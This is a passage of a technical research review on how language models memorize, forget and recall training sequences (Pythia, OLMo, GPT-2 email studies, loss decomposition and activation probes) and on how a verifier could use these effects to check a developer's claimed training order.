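For some sequences, the count fell from above 50 at step 10,000 to below 10 at some point in the next 10,000 steps, although the model had not trained on them again. Duan, Khona and colleagues call this latent memorization. They suspected that the weights still held the memory, and that further training changes the weights in a way that is random with respect to any one old sequence. If so, adding random noise to the weights should also bring the sequences back.

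They made 200 copies of the model, added a small random number to every weight in each copy, and kept the best continuation from the 200. With noise of 0.002 per weight, the copies of the step-10,000 model recited the latent sequences about as well as the step-19,000 model did. Adding noise to the step-19,000 model changed little. The method did not recover sequences the model had seen but never recited, or sequences it had not yet seen. Drawing 200 random continuations from the unchanged model, at each of four levels of randomness, did not reliably recover the latent sequences.

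The distances between checkpoints fit the idea that training acts like noise. The weights had moved by 0.0044 after 1,000 steps, 0.0082 after 4,000 and 0.012 after 9,000. Random movements add up in proportion to the square root of the number of steps, and these distances grew slightly more slowly than that. If these figures are averages per weight, as their size suggests, the added noise was less than half the size of the change from 1,000 steps of training.

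The noise test takes a lot of computation because 200 model copies must generate 64 tokens for each passage. Measuring loss takes less. At a checkpoint where the model could not recite the latent sequences, its loss on them was already much lower than on the other two groups. A verifier who measures loss is therefore less likely to be misled by a disappearance than one who tests recitation.

But neither the noise nor the loss shows that a single exposure caused the memory. The researchers selected the latent sequences because the model later recited them, but did not select the unseen sequences this way. A passage that becomes predictable as the model improves would also have a low loss early and a good continuation later. One of their printed examples is a blog's disclaimer telling readers to check product claims with the manufacturer. Many blogs carry similar text, and the shared wording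 is only about 26 tokens long, too short for the 30-token filter to catch. A fairer control would use sequences that the model had not yet seen but later came to recite.

*Sleeping Secrets* (2026) uses "hidden" only to describe behaviour, because a model's failure to produce a piece of information shows neither that the information is gone nor that it is stored intact.

### Early checkpoints as predictors of the final model

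Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, measured how the set of recited sequences changes over a whole run. They tested the first 23 million sequences of Pythia's training data, which the earliest checkpoint they tested had already seen. For each sequence, they ran the standard extractability test, prompting the model with 32 tokens and checking whether it reproduced the next 32. They then used the sequences each checkpoint recited to predict what the final model would recite. Precision is the share of sequences recited at the checkpoint that the final model also recites. Recall is the share of the final model's recited sequences that the checkpoint had already recited.

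| Share of training completed | Precision, 6.9 billion parameters | Recall, 6.9 billion | Precision, 12 billion | Recall, 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 0.919 | 0.513 | 0.918 | 0.500 |
| 45% | 0.910 | 0.658 | 0.913 | 0.641 |
| 72% | 0.915 | 0.816 | 0.916 | 0.809 |
| 86% | 0.945 | 0.918 | 0.943 | 0.916 |

These are corrected figures. An earlier draft reported much higher recall because of an error in the analysis code.

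The high precision means that the final model still recited about 92% of what it had recited early on. The low recall means that half of what the 12-billion-parameter model recited at the end was missing at the 16% mark. Together, these figures imply that the number of recited sequences grew by about 80% after that point, though all of them came from data the model had already seen. Some of the growth may come from later copies, because the main experiment used the standard Pile, which contains duplicates, and some may come from the model's general improvement.

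If a verifier dated each sequence by the first checkpoint that recited it, the date would be too late for half of the sequences the final model recites, in some cases by more than 100,000 steps.

Memorization of individual sequences also transfers poorly between model sizes. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model recited only 40% of what the 12-billion-parameter model recited, although Lesci and colleagues later found that the smaller model's average memorization grid predicted much of the larger model's. A small model therefore can't be used to identify which passages will carry the timing signal in a larger one.

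### Constant turnover in OLMo

*Learning, Forgetting, Remembering* (Leybzon and Kervadec, 2024) used the same prompt and continuation lengths on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, but with far more checkpoints. Leybzon and Kervadec took the first 64 tokens of about 1.2 million documents and tested them at 112 checkpoints, 5,000 steps apart. The final model recited 26,423 of these sequences, or 2.2%. About 18,000 others were recited by at least one earlier checkpoint but not by the final model.

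Many sequences switched back and forth between being recited and not being recited. Most often, a sequence that the final model recited had gone through 15 to 20 separate periods of recitation. At the checkpoint 75% of the way through training, the model recited 24,687 sequences. It had not recited 4,722 of these one checkpoint earlier, and it failed to recite 4,538 of the 24,687 one checkpoint later. Only 129 of the 4,722 had never been recited before. A verifier who took all 4,722 as signs of fresh training would have been wrong in at least 97% of cases.

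Some of the returning sequences had changed by only a word or two, while others had turned into completely different text. Leybzon and Kervadec could explain the returns only by another exposure, which they considered unlikely in deduplicated data.

The same turnover misleads anyone who selects passages by how well the model recalls them at one checkpoint. Of the sequences the model recited at the 75% checkpoint, it recited 81% one checkpoint earlier and 82% one checkpoint later. A plot of these sequences therefore peaks there, and it would peak at whatever checkpoint the researchers had chosen. Passages that the model trained on just before a checkpoint should show a steep rise followed by a slower fall. To avoid a false peak, a verifier has to choose passages from the training record before looking at how well the model predicts them.

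### Whether early data sticks

The two studies differ most on training order. Biderman and colleagues started from the earlier finding that a sequence's position in Pythia's training data does not affect whether the model memorizes it. Leybzon and Kervadec concluded that order matters a great deal and that early memories "crystallize". Of the 3,096 sequences that OLMo recited at step 5,000, it still recited 94% at the end of training, and it recited 49% at every checkpoint in the last 80% of training. Of the sequences it recited at the tenth checkpoint, it recited only about 20% at all of those checkpoints. Leybzon and Kervadec tentatively recommend placing sensitive data in the middle of training.

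The persistence figures are close, at 94% in OLMo and 92% precision in Pythia. The disagreement comes from the two studies using "early" differently. Biderman and colleagues knew that the model had trained on every sequence they tested. Leybzon and Kervadec could not find OLMo's data order, so they knew when the model first recited a sequence but not when it had first trained on it.

A rough calculation suggests that the two are often far apart. By step 5,000, OLMo had processed 22 billion of its 2,455 billion tokens, or 0.9%. If the developers shuffled the data evenly, the model had seen about 10,900 of the 1.2 million sampled documents. If those included all 3,096 that it could recite, it had memorized 28% of the sampled documents it had seen, compared with 2.2% for the finished model. Most of the 3,096 were therefore probably passages that the model could complete without having seen that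 particular copy, such as licence texts and standard page headers. The sample consisted of document openings, where such text is common. A model that keeps seeing near-copies of a passage has no time to forget it, which would look like crystallization.

Other differences may add to the contrast. The Pythia study compared seven checkpoints, while the OLMo study compared 112, which reveals many more short lapses. Requiring exact recitation also makes tiny changes count as forgetting. For example, one OLMo sequence counted as forgotten at a single checkpoint, where the model had changed only its closing words.

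Leybzon and Kervadec repeated their analysis on the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and found similar but weaker trends. They took this as evidence that the learning rate schedule was not the cause, because they believed Pythia's learning rate was constant. However, Lesci and colleagues found that the rate changed and that memorization in Pythia followed it, so the Pythia result does not rule out the schedule as a cause. Pythia's data order is public, so researchers could settle the question by counting recitations of each sequence only after the model had trained on it. Leybzon and Kervadec call for experiments that place the same data at different points in training.

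### Email addresses that later text brings back

A sequence's return can also have an identifiable trigger. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on Wikipedia text with inserted email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public archive of company emails. Each address appeared once. After every 10% of training, they gave the model 25,000 short prompts from unrelated web pages and collected the addresses it produced.

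The model resumed producing some addresses when later training text shared fragments with them, such as a first name. It produced others for the first time long after its only exposure to them. Late in training, these delayed appearances were about three times as common as immediate ones.

To test whether the delay was inevitable, the researchers went back to the exposure for four delayed addresses and continued training on fresh data, seven times per address. The address became extractable in about 36% of these trials, so many different sets of data could trigger it, but most did not. In another experiment, they took the segment of training data before each of 177 delayed addresses appeared, removed all text with overlapping names, and retrained on it. After this, 167 of the addresses (94%) no longer appeared.

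The second result somewhat overstates the effect of the overlap. Any change to the training data can stop an address from appearing, as happened in 64% of the trials with fresh data. The 94% should therefore be compared with 64% rather than zero, although the 64% comes from only four addresses. A simple classifier that used overlap with later text to distinguish delayed addresses from others with the same first name provides better evidence. It found 87% of all delayed addresses, and 94% of the addresses it picked out were delayed.

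The rest of the training data can affect how well a model memorizes a passage, even when the passage and its exposures stay the same. When Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned one model on a tenth of the addresses and another on all of them, the second produced more than seven times as many addresses from that tenth. If a developer secretly added similar text, the listed passages could therefore seem better memorized than an honest record would predict. These were small fine-tuning runs, and the researchers measured extraction, so the size of the effect on loss in pretraining is unknown.

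### Loss that moves without any exposure

The loss on a single token can rise and fall sharply even if the model never trains on the text that contains it. Chang, Tu and Bergen, in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2024), trained five GPT-2-style models with 124 million parameters, each with a different random seed and data order. They measured the loss on a million tokens of held-out text at 222 checkpoints. The average loss fell smoothly, but the loss on many single tokens jumped suddenly in either direction. In extreme cases, the loss on a token rose by more than 2.5 bits, cutting its probability to less than a fifth of its earlier value, before the models eventually predicted it very well.

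Such a jump has little effect on the loss of a long passage. A rise of 2.5 bits adds 0.0017 to the per-example loss when averaged over 1,000 tokens, but 0.054 when averaged over 32, which is comparable to the peak effect of an exposure in the OLMo 2 experiment of Banaei and colleagues. A verifier should therefore prefer long passages. The tokens that fluctuated most were rare ones and those that were unlikely given the four preceding tokens. These probably include many of the names and numbers that make a passage distinctive.

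Much of this movement recurs across training runs. A typical token's curve in the first run was closer to its own curve in a second run than to the curves of 99.9% of other tokens. The five runs used different data orders, so the recurring jumps cannot depend on which examples came just before them. Chang, Tu and Bergen attribute them to stages in the models' development, in which some abilities emerge only after others. A verifier could remove the shared part of the movement by subtracting the loss, at the same step, of a reference model trained on the same kind of data in a different order.

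### What the irregularities do to an estimated date

Choi and colleagues' data-order test is fairly robust to sequences that the model forgets and later recalls at random. It samples many passages from a claimed segment, and random jumps raise the loss on some and lower it on others. However, a verifier who uses the remaining gain to date a set of passages can get the wrong date, because some irregularities shift the average in one direction.

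The table applies the logarithmic line from the OLMo experiment to invented passages, all 10,000 steps old. On this line, the gain falls by 0.1 each time the age grows by a factor of 2.72, and it reaches zero at 25,000 steps.

| Passages in the sample | Average remaining gain | Estimated age in steps |
|---|---|---|
| All fade along the line | 0.092 | 10,000 |
| All fade, with random jumps up and down | 0.092 | 10,000 on average |
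| 10% also have a copy that the model saw 500 steps ago | 0.131 | 6,800 |
| 5% never fade and keep a gain of 0.8 | 0.127 | 7,000 |
| Related later text raises every gain by 0.02 | 0.112 | 8,200 |

A larger sample reduces the error from the random jumps, but it doesn't change the other three errors if the shares stay the same.

When a passage appears more than once in the training data, its estimated age mostly reflects the newest copy, because that copy contributes most of the remaining gain, as with the repeated passages in the Hubble models of Wei and colleagues. A verifier can search the training record for copies and drop the affected passages, but it cannot find copies in undeclared data, and a search for exact matches misses paraphrases. Using the median gain instead of the average helps only a little, moving the estimate in the duplicate example from 6,800 to about 7,700 steps.

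Duplicates also weaken the test for skipped data. Suppose a developer skipped half of a segment, but the model trained on close copies of a fifth of the skipped passages elsewhere in the same segment. Those passages look trained, so the estimated upper limit on the skipped share falls to about 40%, below the true 50%. A larger sample would reduce the random error in this estimate but not the bias.

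A sequence that the model never forgets cannot be dated from its forgetting curve, and a few such sequences can make an average curve seem to level off. In the example where they make up 5% of passages, the estimate cannot exceed about 16,800 steps, even for a sample that is 100,000 steps old. A verifier can correct for this by measuring the share of never-forgotten sequences among marked passages, but only if the marked passages resemble the disputed ones. Repetition and complexity both change how likely a model is to memorize a sequence, and Eichin and colleagues found that later updates disturb duplicated and rare sequences to different degrees.

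Errors caused by related later text are the hardest of these to remove, because such text can make the model appear to remember a whole collection better. Emails in one company's archive share names, so later training on similar emails could make the whole archive look recent. The verifier needs a comparison group with the same names and style that the model did not train on, but such a group may not exist.

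Persistent sequences are still useful for detecting a record that joins two training runs. In such a record, every checkpoint before the join should reproduce some sequences that the checkpoints after it do not. The verifier would first have to discard sequences that unrelated models also reproduce, such as licence texts, because those would persist after the join. The test would work best when the two runs used different data, because a second model trained on the same data may reproduce many of the same sequences.

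## Why memorized Pythia sequences gain and lose ground

The researchers who studied single sequences recorded what a model lost and recovered, but mostly had to guess why. To find the reasons, Eichin and colleagues split the change in a sequence's loss at a training step into the parts that come from each training example, momentum and weight decay. In Pythia, training on other data tends to raise the loss on memorized sequences that occur often, but has little such effect on those that occur rarely.

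### Splitting one change in loss

A gradient lists, for every weight, how fast the loss on a passage changes as that weight increases. An update is a list of the same length, with the amount that the optimizer subtracts from each weight. In AdamW, each update is a sum of one part for every sequence in the batch, a momentum part carried over from earlier batches, and a weight decay part. For a sequence $x$, a batch $B_s$ and weights that move from $\theta_s$ to $\theta_{s+1}$, the loss therefore changes by

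$$\ell(\theta_{s+1};x)-\ell(\theta_s;x)=\sum_{z\in B_s} I_s^{z}(x)+I_s^{\text{momentum}}(x)+I_s^{\text{decay}}(x)$$

Each term on the right has the same form, where $u$ is the relevant part of the update and $\Phi_s(x)$ is the gradient of the loss on $x$, averaged along the straight line between the old and the new weights:

$$I_s^{u}(x) = -\,\lVert \Phi_s(x)\rVert \; \lVert u\rVert \; \cos\big(\Phi_s(x),u\big)$$

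The first factor is the sequence's sensitivity, which is how strongly its loss reacts to changes in the weights. The second is the size of the update. The third is the alignment of the two directions, which ranges from 1 to −1. Positive alignment lowers the loss on $x$, negative alignment raises it, and at zero the update changes the model without affecting the loss on $x$.

Take a model with two weights and a sequence with a loss of 3.00 and an average gradient of (3, 4), which gives a sensitivity of 5. To keep the sums short, the gradient stays the same throughout. Each of these updates has a size of 0.1:

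| Update | Subtracted from the two weights | Alignment | Change in loss | Loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the sequence itself | 0.10 and 0 | 0.60 | −0.30 | 2.70 |
| Training on other text | 0.06 and −0.08 | −0.28 | +0.14 | 2.84 |
| Training on unrelated text | 0.08 and −0.06 | 0 | 0 | 2.84 |

The second update undoes nearly half of the gain, while the third, which is just as large, undoes none of it. If the sequence were half as sensitive, both the gain and the loss would have been half as large.

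The split is exact because it uses the average gradient along the path. Suppose a loss equals the square of a single weight, which moves from 1 to 0.5. Multiplying the starting gradient of 2 by the distance moved gives a fall of 1.00, while the average gradient of 1.5 gives the true fall of 0.75. *LCA* (2019) had already divided loss changes among weights and training steps in this way, and *ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2025) added training examples and extended the mathematics to AdamW. Computers have to approximate the average from points on the path. With 100 points, the reconstruction matched every classification decision of three small trained networks, but with 10 points it matched only 75% of the decisions of the one transformer among them.

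### 128 sequences and simulated updates

Eichin and colleagues studied the deduplicated Pythia models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with the 1-billion model as the main case. For each model they drew 32 sequences of 64 tokens from each of four classes:

| Class | Copies in the training data | Does the final model recite it? |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent, memorized | more than 5 | yes |
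| Rare, memorized | 1 to 5 | yes |
| Frequent control | more than 5 | no |
| Rare control | 1 to 5 | no |

An appendix gives the frequent controls five copies or fewer, which contradicts the main text and is evidently a slip. The division into frequent and rare sequences comes from *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024), which calls the frequent type recitation and the rare type recollection. It sets the threshold at six copies because memorized and unmemorized text differ most in perplexity there. Rare sequences made up 4.5% of what the smallest Pythia model memorized and 11.3% of what the largest did, so the newer study's equal-sized classes greatly over-represent them.

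Eichin and colleagues worked without optimizer states, so they simulated a single update at each of 33 checkpoints. The batch combined 1,024 sequences from the end of the training data with the sequences under study. They estimated one of Adam's running averages from 256 other sequences and calculated that this distorts the update by less than 10%.

Leaving out momentum, the other average, matters more. In Pythia's settings, each new batch supplies only a tenth of the momentum, so a passage has most of its direct effect over the next few dozen steps. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that recall of a sequence inserted into Pythia training peaked 25 to 100 steps later, probably for this reason. Alignment does not depend on the size of an update, so the comparison between classes should still hold without momentum. But a single batch is noisier than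 an average over many, which would make any steady opposition look weaker than it is.

The paper also describes the simulated batch as text that only the last checkpoint had seen, but checkpoints from the second pass through the data had probably already trained on it once.

### Where the classes part

In the 1-billion-parameter model, the loss on frequent memorized sequences separated from the controls by step 256, and the loss on rare ones by step 1,000. Eichin and colleagues conclude that much memorization happens very early, before the model has learned basic grammar.

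That reading is hard to defend for the rare sequences. In 1,000 steps the model covers about 1% of a full pass, so a sequence with five copies has roughly a 5% chance of having appeared. The model had therefore probably trained on one or two of the 32 at most. The rest must have been easier to predict from the start, or the model had trained on similar text. Prashanth and colleagues found that rare memorized prose is often legal or liturgical, and they suspect that the model learns the slight differences between many versions. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization* describes four types of sequence that seem to be memorized after one exposure but are not. According to the paper, a Pythia model with fewer than 6.9 billion parameters is extremely unlikely to memorize an arbitrary sequence word for word in one exposure, given Pythia's batch size. Early memorization is more plausible for the frequent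 sequences, since a licence notice with 1,000 copies would have appeared two or three times by step 256.

The alignments are the main result:

| Class | Alignment with its own update | Alignment with updates from other data |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent, memorized | 0.3 to 0.4 | positive until step 128, negative from step 256 and falling to the end |
| Rare, memorized | about 0.25 | around zero |
| Both control groups | about 0.18 | around zero |

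Even a sequence's own update is far from perfectly aligned with it. Under plain gradient descent with tiny steps, the alignment would be 1. Adam divides the correction to each weight by the typical size of recent gradients there, which turns the update away from the sequence's own direction. The update turns away less for memorized sequences.

Frequent memorized sequences also had the highest sensitivity and the smallest updates of their own. Both quantities start from nearly the same gradient, so this pattern suggests that the sequences' gradients fall largely on weights where other text also produces large gradients. That would make the sequences vulnerable to overwriting as the model trains on other text.

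Eichin and colleagues conclude that frequent sequences need their copies because other data keeps eroding the memory, while rare memorized sequences occupy directions that other updates barely touch. But the repetition may itself cause some of the erosion. Suppose a licence notice appears in every tenth batch. Its loss settles at the level where the drop at each appearance equals the rise over the nine batches in between, so those nine batches must raise its loss on average. Repetition alone can thus produce the negative alignment. Selection may explain part of the result for rare sequences. The final model would no longer recite a rare sequence that later updates had strongly opposed, so the researchers would not have drawn it for this class.

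### Lower layers

The same equation applies to any group of weights, so the researchers could locate the gains and losses within the model. The loss on memorized sequences was most sensitive to changes in the lower layers, where the sequences' alignment with their own updates was also highest. Among layer types, alignment was highest in the feed-forward layers (blocks that process each token position separately), where the controls reached about half that level. The opposing effects of other data and weight decay on frequent sequences were also concentrated in the lowest four layers. Large contributions of opposite sign can cancel across layers, so the loss can stay steady while the weights are still changing.

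In larger models the opposition in the lower layers was weaker, and in the largest ones weight decay even helped memorization slightly. Eichin and colleagues offer this as an explanation for Tirumala and colleagues' finding that larger models forget less, but they disagree with the same study's finding that larger models memorize faster.

To test whether they had found the right weights, they set to zero the ones that had done most to lower the loss on memorized sequences. When they scored each weight's contribution up to step 2,000, removing about one weight in 5,000 left the final 1-billion-parameter model reciting almost none of those sequences. With scores from later in training, removing one in 50,000 was enough. The loss on control sequences rose by less than 0.1 in the smaller interventions.

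However, a model's failure to recite a sequence does not show that the memory is gone, since a model that misses one token in ten recites a 32-token continuation only about 3% of the time. The evidence that a single attention head (a unit that draws information from earlier tokens) is responsible for memorization in models up to 1 billion parameters is even weaker. Removing that head raised the control loss by about 0.25, and no single head had the same effect in models of 1.4 billion parameters or more.

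### Predicting which sequences will last

The researchers then trained a linear classifier to tell the 64 memorized sequences from the 64 controls, using measurements from one checkpoint at a time. At step 10,000 of the 1-billion-parameter model, the classifier was 84.4% accurate using only the loss, 75.0% using the alignments, sensitivity and update size, and 90.6% using all the measurements. Accuracy with all the measurements peaked at 96.1% at step 40,000. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model at step 10,000, accuracy was 77.3% with only the loss and 88.3% with all the measurements.

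With 128 sequences, the gain in the 1-billion-parameter model is 116 correct answers instead of 108, which could easily be luck. The larger model's gain of 14 sequences is more convincing. Every version of the classifier was already right 67–69% of the time up to step 256, when the model had processed about 0.25% of a full pass through the training data, so some of the accuracy must come from the kind of text and not from memory of it.

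The balanced sample also makes the method look better than it would at natural proportions. If one training sequence in 100 is memorized, and a classifier is right 96% of the time on both groups, only about one in five of the sequences it flags would be memorized. Biderman and colleagues worked with the natural proportions when they used early checkpoints to predict which sequences the final model would memorize, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

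In the combined classifier, alignment with a sequence's own update improved predictions only a little beyond using the loss alone. Sensitivity and alignment with other data improved them the most, particularly early on. Two sequences with the same loss can therefore differ in how well they stay memorized during further training.

### The class of a sequence and the date on its curve

If some classes of passages are forgotten faster than others, the same point on a forgetting curve can correspond to very different ages. On the line that Chang and colleagues fitted to repeated passages in OLMo, a passage that has kept 35% of its gain is about 1,000 steps old. Suppose one class of passages loses its gain twice as fast as this line per tenfold increase in steps, and another half as fast, with both starting from the line's level at step 10. A passage that has kept 35% would then be 100 steps old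 in the first class and 100,000 in the second. These rates are invented, because Eichin and colleagues did not measure how fast the loss advantage fades after a single exposure.

Their alignments also don't show how fast they are forgotten. With the sensitivity and update size of the two-weight example, an average alignment of −0.0006 is enough to raise the loss by 0.3 over 1,000 steps, but it would look like zero on a plot that also has to show values of 0.4. Alignment "around zero" is therefore compatible with the steady forgetting that other experiments found in ordinary passages.

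A verifier can separate frequent from rare passages before looking at any loss by counting their copies in the training record. The record doesn't show whether a rare passage will resist later updates, but the verifier could estimate this from the committed checkpoint just before the claimed segment, using the same measurements as the classifier. Computing these for a whole training set is infeasible, as Eichin and colleagues acknowledge, but computing them for a few hundred disputed passages would be manageable. Marked passages inserted for calibration should then match the disputed ones in both copy count and estimated resistance to later updates.

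There is other evidence against dating every sequence from one curve. Panwar, Weiss and colleagues (2025), in *For Better or for Worse, Transformers Seek Patterns for Memorization*, followed memorization over several passes through the data and found that recency alone does not determine it. They attribute memorization to the patterns that a model recognises in the text.

### Listed as memorized, but not recited

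The two memorized classes come from the catalogue of recited sequences that Biderman and colleagues compiled. Eichin and colleagues failed to reproduce 10–20% of its entries across model sizes, so three to six of the 32 sequences in each memorized class may not meet the class definition.

Very few wrong tokens can produce that rate. If a model's top choice differs from the catalogue at 0.3% of positions, about 10% of 32-token continuations fail, and at 0.7% about 20% fail. Numerical rounding could cause this many changes. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models on the same prompts in two 16-bit number formats, always taking the most probable token, and 49–100% of the outputs differed. For one 1.1-billion-parameter model, 59 of 100 outputs differed, and in 30 of those 59 the two leading tokens were exactly tied in one of the formats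 at the point where the outputs diverged. The two leading scores were within 0.001 of each other at 0.7–1.4% of all steps. A model reciting from memory is usually more certain of its next token, so rounding may not account for every failure.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that such outputs also change with the type or number of graphics processors and with the batch size, and that 32-bit arithmetic removes nearly all of the variation. Eichin and colleagues used 32-bit arithmetic for all but the largest model, so their results should be stable, but they may not match a catalogue made in a different numerical format.

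The catalogue may contain errors. The file history of EleutherAI's *pythia-memorized-evals* shows that its maintainers added a second list for the deduplicated 1-billion-parameter model, labelled "new", without explanation. Eichin and colleagues do not specify which version they used. Prashanth and colleagues left out the 160-million-parameter model because its list looked anomalous, possibly because of a bug, but the newer study includes it. Neither problem would explain failures at all model sizes.

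Biderman and colleagues doubted that strict recitation is the right measure for following memorization through training, and suggested the share of correctly reproduced tokens as a more natural one. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) instead counts a passage as extractable if $n$ sampled continuations would include the exact text at least once with probability at least $p$. Suppose that the model gives the correct token and a wrong one the same probability, 0.48, at one position in a passage, and produces all the other tokens correctly with a combined probability of 0.9. Rounding decides whether the passage passes the strict test, but ten samples would contain the exact text with a probability of 99.7% on either machine, and the per-example loss would differ between the machines by less than 0.0001.

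## Training order read from a model's internal activations

Loss, recall and extraction all measure a model's output. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) looked for training order in a model's internal activations. They fine-tuned small models on one dataset after another and could recover the order of the datasets from the activations. Differences in the models' confidence did not fully explain this result.

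### Activations and probes

A language model processes text in layers. At every token, each layer passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Llama-3.2-1B, the main model in the study, has 16 layers, each with 2,048 activations per token.

A linear probe tests whether activations carry a particular piece of information. It multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. For activations $a$, weights $w$ and an offset $b$, the probability that an item comes from a late stage of training is

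$$P(\text{late}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot a+b)}}$$

Suppose there are only two activations, with weights of 2 and −1 and no offset. An item with activations of 0.6 and 0.4 has a weighted sum of 0.8 and a 69% probability of being late. An item with activations of 0.1 and 0.5 has a weighted sum of −0.3 and a 43% probability of being late.

The researchers choose the probe's weights using items whose date they know. A probe with 2,048 weights can separate a small set of items by luck, so only its accuracy on held-out items counts.

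### Six datasets in a known order

The training data were 64,000 question-answer pairs about 16,000 famous people, four per person. Krasheninnikov and colleagues replaced each name with a random alias so that the model could not draw on facts from its earlier training. They divided the people among six datasets and trained the model on each in turn for five passes. At 128 examples per batch, each dataset takes about 420 updates.

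The researchers then asked the model what an alias means, a type of question not included in the fine-tuning, and recorded the layer 13 activations at the last token. Averaging these over all the people in each stage gives six points, one per stage. To line the points up, the researchers used the average difference between the first and last stages as a direction in activation space.

Computing the direction from the first and last stages separates those two stages in the runs that supplied it, so the evidence in those runs comes from the four stages in between. In all four independent runs, each with different aliases, the points fell roughly on a straight line in the order of training. Two of these runs were not used to compute the direction. If training order left no trace, six points would fall in the right sequence by chance once in 720 tries. Directions computed from stages 3 and 5,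 or 5 and 6, also gave the right order, but directions computed from neighbouring early stages swapped a few points.

The points fall on a straight line partly because of the projection. They form a slight curve when plotted along the two directions in which they differ most. Those two directions account for only 1.1% of the variation in single activations, so the signal is a small part of what the model computes. The gaps between recent stages are wider than those between old ones, as they would be on a logarithmic forgetting curve.

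### What the probes could tell apart

For each pair of stages, the researchers trained probes on 80% of the people and tested them on the remaining 20%. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| What the probe had to distinguish | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People from stage 1 and stage 6, random aliases | over 90% |
| The same, with aliases such as "prickly cyan mouse" | about 80% |
| Stage 1 and stage 6 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, training only a small add-on to the weights | about 85% |
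| Random aliases, after 30 more passes over all the data mixed together | about 63% |
| Natural aliases, after the same mixed training | about 60% |
| Which of two stages contained an exact training question | about 60% |
| The exact question, after mixed training | chance |

Probes for neighbouring stages were less accurate, especially for early stages. The researchers also fine-tuned a two-stage model to name an alias's stage, and it was correct for 79.8% of aliases held out of the fine-tuning. The main findings held for Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. They also held when each stage was a single pass over 20 different examples per person, so the effect does not depend on repeating identical text.

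The exact-question rows are closest to what a verifier asks. In that test, every person appeared in both stages but with different questions in each, so the probe could not use the model's familiarity with the person to tell the stages apart. It had to date a specific piece of training text, and most of the signal disappeared. The strong results, by contrast, come from dating when the model trained on a person, with 20 examples about that person. An accuracy of 60% is still useful across many passages, because 100 independent passages would give about 60 correct answers, two standard deviations above the 50 expected from guessing.

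### Latest exposure, with exceptions

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested whether the signal reflects the first or the latest exposure by training on one of the six datasets again as a seventh stage. That dataset's point moved to the most recent end of the line. It would have stayed in place if the signal recorded the first exposure, so this result rules that out. Forgetting curves behave similarly, because a second exposure restarts them.

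Re-exposure to a dataset sometimes also moved the datasets that had originally followed it along with it, and their order reversed. A stage of 15 passes appeared more recent than one of five. An old text that a developer repeated many times could therefore look newer than it is, and a developer could deliberately make an old dataset look recent by training on it once more.

After 30 passes over all six datasets shuffled together, every dataset was equally recent, yet the six points still lay in their original order, only closer together. Probe accuracy fell mostly in the first few passes and then barely changed, ending at 63%. That is well above chance, since the standard error is 1.5 percentage points with about 1,070 people in the test set, and reporting the best of several probes might add two or three points to the accuracy. The researchers suggest that training has no reason to erase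 a distinction that does not interfere with its objective, and leave a more exact interpretation to future work.

This persistence is weak evidence of how long the signal would survive ordinary training. The 30 passes make about 15,000 updates, but they repeat the same 64,000 short examples. At roughly 20 tokens per example, all six datasets would fit into a single Pythia batch. Bordt and colleagues found that forgetting stalls when training repeats a small corpus but continues on fresh text.

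### Confidence and loss as explanations

A model may just be more confident about recent aliases, in which case the probe would be an indirect measure of loss. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this by balancing the data. They binned examples from two training stages by six statistics of the activations, such as overall magnitude, and discarded examples until each bin held equal numbers from both stages. They did the same with seven statistics of the output, including its entropy, a measure of uncertainty. At most token positions, probes trained on balanced data did about as well as probes trained on random samples of the same size. Balancing on the uncertainty and variety of 20 sampled continuations lowered accuracy by several points, but most of the signal remained.

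Probe accuracy was 50%, as it should be, in three further checks, which used a model trained on the mixed data from the start, a model without any fine-tuning, and a probe trained on shuffled labels.

A more specific objection comes from a blog post, *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions*. In most later layers of Llama-3.2-1B, a linear function of the activations at a token accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the score the model had given that token in advance. If recent data has a lower loss, the probes for training order may be detecting this score. Krasheninnikov and colleagues balanced on the likelihood of the preceding tokens, and this had almost no effect at most positions, which counts against the objection. But they balanced each group of statistics separately, and none of the statistics directly measures how well the model remembers the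 facts about a person. Their evidence makes a trace of training order independent of loss plausible, but doesn't settle the question.

The word "linear" in the paper's title is also a stronger claim than a verifier needs. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) argues that probe accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that a model represents something linearly. For dating, the probe only needs to be accurate on passages outside its training set.

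### What a verifier would need

Reading activations requires access to the weights, but in principle one checkpoint is enough. All six stages could be read from the final model, whereas a memorization delta needs checkpoints from before and after the exposure. In *Timing is Everything*, Fu, Hong and colleagues (2026) instead use only the outputs of successive model versions to infer when an example entered or left the training data. Their attack cannot detect an example added and removed between two versions, a limit they consider unavoidable for anyone who sees only outputs.

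A probe also needs passages of known date, and a verifier gets those dates from the record it is checking. The check can still work if the developer shuffled the data at random, because two claimed segments then differ systematically only in when the model trained on them. A probe trained on some of their passages should succeed on the rest if the record is true, and fail if the developer invented the order. But the accuracy would be the same if the developer had swapped the two segments, so the verifier needs a reference point, such as marked passages inserted at known steps, to learn which came first. Unseen text might also work, because in the fine-tuned models it lay at the opposite end of the line from the latest data. However, the oldest stage eventually became indistinguishable from unseen data along the original direction, and only a different projection kept them apart.

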